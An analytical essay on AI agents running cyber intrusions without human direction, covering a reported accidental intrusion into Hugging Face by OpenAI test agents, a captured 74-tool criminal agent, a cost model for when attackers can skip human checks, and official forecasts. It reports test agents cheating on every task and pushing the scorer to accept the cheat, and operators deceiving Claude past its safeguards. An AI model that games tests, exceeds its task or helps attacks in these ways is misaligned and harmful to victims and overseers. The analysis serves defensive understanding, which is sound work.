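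The Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence so far that agents can carry out a long intrusion without a person directing them. Hugging Face discovered and announced it before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had the agents' records, and CrowdStrike, a security company, helped it validate the main findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a separate investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, whose staff spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They state that OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions except what they mark in the report.

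The agents also had the advantage of a score from the test. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they developed a way to cheat on all the test's tasks, and then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. A criminal's agent usually has no such score for a whole operation. JADEPUFFER's agent could have passed a test that checked only whether it had encrypted the data and left a ransom note.

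### An agent designed for 100,000 actions

Some criminals are already trying to do without people during an attack. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured the complete instructions for an agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without approval. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that the agent had about 74 tools. Its tasks included finding targets, breaking in, stealing passwords, installing cryptocurrency-mining software on victims' computers, and reinfecting machines after their owners had cleaned them.

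Symantec obtained the instructions through a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent looks for such services so it can run on somebody else's model without paying. The decoy didn't execute the agent's tools, so Symantec learned what the makers wanted the agent to do but not how often it succeeds or what mistakes it makes. The limit of 100,000 actions is likewise evidence only of what the makers hoped the agent could do.

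The design does fit a criminal who can tolerate errors. Each infected machine earns only a little money from mining, so losing one matters little, and other software can check whether the mining software is running. Failed attempts also cost the attacker almost nothing, because the owner of the hijacked service pays for the computing power.

However, borrowing a model has a serious drawback for the attacker because whoever runs the service controls the model's answers. A defender who sets up a decoy service can record everything the agent sends, as Symantec did, and could in principle return false or useless answers. Those answers could mislead the agent at every step, whereas a false response from a target misleads it about only one.

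Symantec found nothing new in the agent's individual techniques. AWS, Baciu and Clark reached the same conclusion about the attacks they studied, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents were faster but not novel. Errors matter less to attackers when the techniques are familiar, because the signs of success are well known and an agent can check for them. But defenders can recognize those techniques too, and can set alarms for failed attempts as well as successful ones.

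## How reliable an agent must be to run unchecked

The makers of the agent that Symantec captured decided in advance to let it take up to 100,000 actions without approval. Whether such a decision is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is right, how serious its mistakes are and how much work it would take to catch them.

### When a check is worth its price

Suppose an agent proposes an action that is right with probability *p*. A right action gains the attacker *V*, and a wrong one loses *L*. For a price *c*, the attacker can first have the action checked by someone who is never mistaken, and drop it if it is wrong. On average,

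acting unchecked yields *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*

checking first yields *pV* − *c*

The attacker gains *V* equally often either way, so *V* drops out of the comparison. A check costs *c* every time and saves *L* whenever the agent is wrong. Checking therefore pays only while

*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

The right-hand side is the reliability threshold. If a mistake costs less than a check, checking never pays, however bad the agent is. (An attacker with a very bad agent may do better still by not acting at all.)

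Sometimes nobody can check, as with a well-made decoy. The attacker then faces the choice that Herley analysed, between acting and giving up, and acting pays only if

*p* > *L*/(*V* + *L*)

The table applies both rules to three invented cases. A check costs $50, about the price of 50 minutes of a professional tester's time, and a correct action gains $2,000.

| Cost of a mistake | Example | Checking pays below | With no checker, acting pays above |
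|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | A criminal loses one of many small victims | 50% | 5% |
| $1,000 | A criminal wastes days of work on a company | 95% | 33% |
| $100,000 | A spy loses access to a ministry | 99.95% | 98% |

An agent that is right 90% of the time can run unchecked in the first case but not in the second. The spy can skip checks only if the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 2,000 actions. If the agent is right 99% of the time, its mistakes cost the spy an average of $1,000 per action, so a $50 check is worth paying for. If no checker were available, the spy would still let the same agent act.

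An attacker also has to know that the agent is above the threshold. To be 95% confident, they would need to see five successes in a row in the first case, 59 in the second and about 6,000 in the third. A criminal with many targets can collect 59 results from attacks they would carry out anyway. A spy cannot test the agent on 6,000 real ministries, and success on a practice network is weaker evidence of how it will perform on a real one. The spy may therefore keep checking the agent's work long after the agent has become reliable enough to run unchecked.

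An attacker who expects to be discovered soon has more reason to let the agent act without approval, because the access may be lost during the wait. GTG-1002's operators mostly stopped work at six and took weekends off, so an agent that asked for approval at six on a Friday would have waited 63 hours. Suppose the access is worth $10,000 and the defenders have a 0.5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and ending the operation, even while the agent is idle. The attacker then has a 27% chance of losing the access during the wait, an expected loss of about $2,700 on top of the $50 for the operator's time. If a mistake would also lose the attacker the access, the reliability the agent needs to run unchecked falls from 99.5% to about 72%.

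### Checkers that miss errors

Real checkers overlook mistakes. If a checker catches only a share *s* of them, each check saves less, and the threshold becomes

1 − *c*/(*sL*)

| Cost of a mistake | Checker catches every error | Catches half | Catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | Checking never pays | Checking never pays |
| $1,000 | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| $100,000 | 99.95% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

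An operator who approves whatever the agent proposes has an *s* close to zero. So did the FortiGate attacker, who had less knowledge of the work than the model. For attackers like these, human review is often not worth the money, even if the agent is unreliable.

When mistakes are very expensive, a weak check can be worth paying for and still not make the action worthwhile. Suppose the spy's agent is right 95% of the time and a human checker catches half of its errors. Acting unchecked loses $3,100 on average, and checking first reduces the average loss to $650. Because the spy loses money either way, the best choice is not to act.

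Checkers also reject good results. If they wrongly reject a share *r* of the right actions, each check costs the attacker some gains as well, and the threshold becomes

(*sL* − *c*) / (*sL* + *rV*)

In the $1,000 case, suppose the checker catches 80% of errors. The reliability threshold for running unchecked is then about 94% if the checker never rejects a right action, and 83% if the checker rejects one right action in 20. An operator who has seen too many invented discoveries from the agent may well reject more than that.

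### One operation, many thresholds

Some mistakes set an intrusion back much more than others, so an attack agent has no single reliability threshold. JADEPUFFER's agent lost only seconds when it misread a server reply, but it endangered the whole payoff when it failed to save the encryption key.

An agent must be much more reliable to run unchecked when a single mistake would affect every victim. Suppose a faulty payment system costs a criminal $100 per victim, and checking it costs $50. With one victim, skipping the check saves money on average only if the agent is more than 50% likely to get the system right. With 1,000 victims, the mistake costs $100,000, so the threshold rises to 99.95%. An attacker therefore has good reason to check the shared software once and leave the individual attacks unchecked, much as JADEPUFFER's operator did between June and July.

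The rule also applies to automatic checks. The cheaper a check is, the more reliable an agent must be before skipping the check saves money. If software can check a result for one cent and a mistake costs $100, checking is worthwhile until the agent is right 99.99% of the time. The attacker then has software check almost everything, and no person has to be present. Defenders should therefore care mostly about whether an agent can run unattended, rather than whether its output is checked.

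Automatic checks can also make human checks unnecessary. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and a mistake costs $1,000. A $50 human check is worth paying for if the agent is right less than 95% of the time, as it is here. Now add software that catches 90% of the errors and passes every correct result. About 97.6% of the results that pass are right, so the human check is no longer worth $50, even though the agent itself hasn't improved.

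### How many agents one person can supervise

Even when it is worth having a person check an agent's work, the checks limit the number of victims only if the people doing them run out of time. Robotics researchers studied a similar problem when they wanted one person to control several robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich call the number of robots one person can effectively operate "fan-out". They calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction effort, which is roughly the time a person needs to set it going again.

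fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

A robot that works alone for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention takes up a sixth of a person's time, so one person can run six.

Anthropic gave two examples of how GTG-1002 divided the time between agent and operator, and a separate estimate for the whole campaign.

| Anthropic's figures | Machine work per unit of human work | Fan-out |
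|---|---|---|
| Breaking in: 1 to 4 hours for the agent, 2 to 10 minutes for the operator | 6 to 120 | 7 to 121 |
| Extracting a database: 2 to 6 hours for the agent, 5 to 20 minutes for the operator | 6 to 72 | 7 to 73 |
| People did 10 to 20% of the total effort | 4 to 9 | 5 to 10 |

The upper ends of the first two rows combine the longest machine time with the shortest human time, which probably exaggerates the typical ratio. But most of the gap between the examples and the overall estimate probably comes from work the examples leave out. The examples count only the minutes an operator spent reading the agent's findings and approving the next step. People also had to choose the targets and set up each campaign, which included persuading Claude that it was taking part in legitimate security testing.

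Suppose the agent worked for two and a half hours and the approval took six minutes, a ratio of 25. For people to have done 15% of the work, they would have had to spend about 26 minutes in total, including 20 on something other than the approval. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't define "effort". If it means a share of tasks rather than of hours, the figures aren't strictly comparable. The overall estimate is still the better guide to how many operators such a group needs, though it may understate the human work because Anthropic couldn't see what the attackers did outside Claude.

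The formula also overstates how many agents one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich found in preliminary experiments that each robot takes more of a person's attention as the number of robots grows. The person has to work out which robot needs help, then remember or rediscover what it was doing. They think this second step, which they call context acquisition, probably limits fan-out more than anything else. If an agent works for 150 minutes and each interruption takes five, one person can run 31 agents. If getting back into each case stretches the interruption to ten minutes, the number drops to 16.

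Olsen and Goodrich also warn that a robot can seem to be doing well when it isn't, for example when it moves quickly towards its target down a dead end. This problem is worse with an agent that invents results. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, base their version of the formula on activity time, the time a robot can work before it needs a new command. Anthropic's one to four hours are closer to an activity time than to a neglect time. They measure how long the agents worked before somebody looked, which could be much longer than the work stayed good.

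Olsen and Goodrich observed that people who didn't trust a robot's abilities intervened sooner. An agent known for making things up could therefore take more of its operator's time even when it is right. Researchers are still revising the measure. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model that they found more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

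Human minutes per victim is the measure that matters for defenders, because a high fan-out doesn't necessarily mean many victims. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can increase neglect time, which raises fan-out, just by slowing the robot down. Conversely, if an agent becomes twice as fast and needs the same approvals, one person can supervise about half as many agents but still reaches as many victims a day.

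At 2 to 20 minutes each, GTG-1002's four to six decisions per campaign would take between 8 minutes and two hours. An operator who did nothing else for eight hours a day could handle 4 to 60 campaigns in that time. If choosing the target was one of those decisions and all of them took equally long, dropping the others would let the same operator handle four to six times as many. That is a substantial gain, but much smaller than the contrast between needing a person and not needing one might suggest. A group could also reach 60 victims a day by hiring more operators.

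### Which operations already pass

Evaluators mostly measure success over whole runs, but the thresholds apply to single actions, so we can only roughly compare the two. The judgements below are based on how much mistakes harm different attackers and on what agents did in tests and real intrusions up to December 2026.

| Operation | Does it pay to run it without a person? |
|---|---|
| Trying known weaknesses on many companies | Yes, because a failed attempt costs almost nothing |
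| Mining cryptocurrency on victims' machines | Probably, because software can check whether the mining program is running |
| Copying a database in one night | Probably, on networks that nobody is actively defending |
| Ransomware | For most steps, but a check of the shared encryption and payment software is worth its price |
| Spying on one organisation for months | Not for actions that could alert the defenders, if the operator can recognise a bad one |
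| Sabotage with a single chance of success | No, because nobody can show in advance that the agent is reliable enough |

Recent attacks fit the first row best. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software built for security testing that lets agents carry out attacks. The NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to the availability of these frameworks, cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited only known kinds of weakness. Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others left a foothold for later activity by agents or people (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

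The downtime may have been deliberate, or the agents may have been clumsy and the attackers didn't mind. The footholds suggest a division of labour that follows from the threshold rule. An agent can make the attempts at thousands of organisations, where failure matters little, and a person can take over at the few where a mistake would now be a serious setback.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that no existing technique can ensure that AI is reliable enough for critical uses. As with the airline in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, that standard matters less to a criminal, because most of the harm falls on somebody else.

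It is hard to forecast when agents will pass the stricter thresholds. In Ord's constant-failure-rate model, doubling the time horizon roughly halves the failures on a short task. Raising the success rate on that task from 95% to 99.95% means cutting failures to a hundredth, which takes nearly seven doublings. That would take about two and a half years at the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, one doubling every 4.7 months, and about four and a half years at its earlier estimate of eight months.

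Both figures could easily be wrong. Failures on short tasks seem to have causes other than length, so they may be harder to eliminate than the model implies. On the other hand, AISI has since tested two models that were well above both trends, and it couldn't tell whether a new, faster trend had begun. Attackers also don't have to wait for better agents if they can make mistakes matter less or have software catch them.

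### What official forecasters expected

In its first forecast of AI's effect on attacks, *Impact of AI on cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC predicted more and worse attacks over two years but considered the more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025. Public evidence supports that timing, since the first documented attack that agents mostly carried out themselves came in September 2025.

The second forecast, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely in the period to 2027 and that skilled attackers would need to remain in the loop. On the British government's standard scale, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25 to 35%.

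The Hugging Face intrusion, fourteen months later, was clearly automated from end to end, and a major AI company is an advanced enough target for most purposes. The intrusion was an accident during a test, so it is weak evidence about what attackers would develop, which was the subject of the forecast. But it counts against the NCSC's claim, stated without any probability, that skilled people would *need* to stay in the loop, because the agents carried out a long intrusion without them.

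One such event is only mild evidence against a probability of 25 to 35%, because events with that probability happen quite often. The assessment also warned that technical surprise was likely, and some of its other predictions look accurate. It predicted that skilled criminals would concentrate on getting around the safeguards of available models and would sell AI-enabled tools as a service. The NCSC described a similar trade, in resold model access, in November 2026.

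Five months before the Hugging Face intrusion, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considered long-term autonomous operation not yet feasible. This was a description of current abilities more than a prediction, and the report gave a reason to expect those abilities to change quickly, because the length of tasks agents could do had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, evidence that is six months old understates the current task length by a factor of 1.8. At AISI's pace of one doubling every 4.7 months, the factor is 2.4. The date of the evidence therefore matters as well as the date of publication when judging any statement about what agents can't do.

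Newer forecasts are more alarming. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months rather than years. The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, rated two predictions for 2028 "highly likely", or roughly 80 to 90%, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*: that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations.

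*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on the day of the NCSC's review that experts hadn't yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true, because the later one concerned attacks on old weaknesses. But victims also take time to notice and report attacks, so the lack of an observed rise was weak evidence that there wasn't one. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December, after two models had solved AISI's Zero Energy range, the NCSC wrote of "a significant step up in cyber capability".

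We would learn little about autonomy if either prediction for 2028 came true. Ransomware can count as AI-powered if a model wrote it, an agent spread it or an agent ran the whole attack, and a state can use AI routinely while an officer approves every step. To test the claim about errors, a forecast would have to specify the human role. For example, will an investigation with access to the attackers' own records show, by the end of 2027, that a criminal group named a victim and received a ransom without a person choosing, approving or correcting any step in between? The answer could be yes even if most attacks still involved people, and a yes would show that criminals can do without them.

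In its annual review, the NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who own the systems, can change them and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. Defenders can use this advantage to make mistakes more damaging to attackers. Alarms that lead to a quick response increase *L* in the threshold rule for every attacker who needs time to reach their goal, and decoys make errors harder for any checker to spot. However, the NCSC adds that defenders have to invest to benefit from this advantage, and the rising number of successful attacks on old weaknesses suggests that many haven't.

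### Why attackers keep people for other reasons

Even an attacker with a perfect agent would need people, most obviously to choose the goal. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but thinks it is unlikely to change what they want. The threshold rule applies only after someone has chosen the operation's goal, because an action can be right or wrong only in relation to that goal.

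Choosing goals can be quick. A spy agency may want to decide on each ministry separately, but a criminal can cover thousands of victims with one decision by telling an agent to attack any company with a certain weakness.

A government office might keep GTG-1002's approval points even if it trusted the agent completely, because each one commits the state to something more serious, and the authority to do that is hard to delegate. But the threshold rule predicts approval at the same points, because mistakes there have the worst consequences. We therefore can't infer from the location of the approval points whether the group was worried about errors or about authority.

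Whether operators keep requiring approvals as agents improve would be better evidence. If they require approvals because agents make errors, groups like GTG-1002 should drop most of them once their agents pass the thresholds. If they want to keep authority over the decisions, the approvals will stay, though operators may read less before giving them. Choosing which data to keep looks more like a matter of preference than of error, and there is evidence that GTG-1002 passed its access to other teams, who presumably had their own views on how to use it.

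Political risk gives leaders a reason to insist on that authority. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which the NCSC said could have cut off power to 500,000 people. A government that orders such an attack risks sanctions or retaliation even if the agent carries it out perfectly, so a leader may want to approve the attack and its timing personally.

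Criminals have less to fear from foreign policy, but as Herley noted, they need people to move the money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Models probably have similar trouble with the checks for opening accounts to receive money. Moving the money comes after the intrusion and is needed only when a victim pays, so it limits a criminal's income before it limits the number of companies attacked.

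Some of the human work in GTG-1002 was needed only because the group used a model run by another company. Operators had to get past Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic could ban their accounts. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no provider to deceive, but must use a model some months behind the best.
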